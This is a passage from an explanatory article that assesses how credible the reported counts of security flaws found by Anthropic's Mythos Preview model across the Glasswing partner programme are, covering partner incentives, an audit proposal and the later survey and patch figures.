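The credits are probably a weaker motive than product sales, because they were worth little to a company that did not want to search its code. Security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike have a clear reason to stress the threat, since doing so helps sell their products, but Apple and JPMorganChase have much less to gain in this way.

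Partners also published results that did not help Anthropic's marketing. Cloudflare, for example, described noisy findings and inconsistent refusals, and Microsoft denied that any one model was responsible for its growing number of patches. Companies only trying to promote Mythos Preview would have had little reason to say these things.

Anthropic combined the partners' counts and gave a separate count only for Cloudflare, so most partners did not have to admit publicly to hundreds of serious flaws in their own products, which they might have been reluctant to do. The partners' openness about the model's failures makes their accounts more credible, but it does not confirm the total.

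An unnamed industry figure with access to the model told the Washington Examiner that some public statements about it were exaggerated, and that it was simply better at coding tasks than earlier models. The newspaper's *Security expert* reports the criticism in connection with claims that the model could hack critical systems on command. The person did not dispute the number of flaws.

Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. An independent audit could partly address his objection without making any flaw public. An auditor bound by confidentiality could pick 100 of the partners' findings at random and try to reproduce them. If 90 were real, the share of real findings in the full set would probably be between 82% and 95%. The auditor could also check the severity ratings and look for duplicates.

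### What Anthropic has disclosed since May

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it repeated the total of 10,000 but gave no new counts from partners. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. A spokesperson said some were government bodies, but CP24 reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members.

At launch, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days (by 6 July) on what it had learned. It may have considered the May report enough to keep this promise. It does not appear to have published a separate report in July, or a breakdown of the 10,000 since then.

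The fullest later figures are from October, based on the survey that 33 organisations answered. They include more than 33,000 serious flaws. Up to 5,500 of these came from Anthropic's own scan, so the 33 organisations found at least 27,500, an average of about 830 each, compared with about 200 in May. However, the survey covered a longer period, and organisations that had found more flaws may have been more likely to answer.

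CNA reports that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because so few partners had supplied data. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, roughly six times as many as had responded. Multiplying by five is therefore reasonable only if the others found nearly as many flaws on average as those that responded. Organisations that joined in June had less time to search, so they may have found far fewer.

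The October figures also include more than 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico. Even if these include all 629 open-source patches on Anthropic's November dashboard, more than 8,600 came from the surveyed organisations. The 217 fixes in the ledger are therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole. If each patch fixed one flaw, 9,300 patches would cover only about 7% of the roughly 134,500 vulnerabilities in the October figures. A patch can fix several flaws, so the true share may be higher.

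These figures are more informative than the May total, but they still rely on what the organisations told Anthropic and combine the first 50 partners with those that joined later. Company filings are unlikely to provide the missing information, because US rules require listed companies to report serious cyberattacks but not every flaw they find and fix before anyone exploits it.
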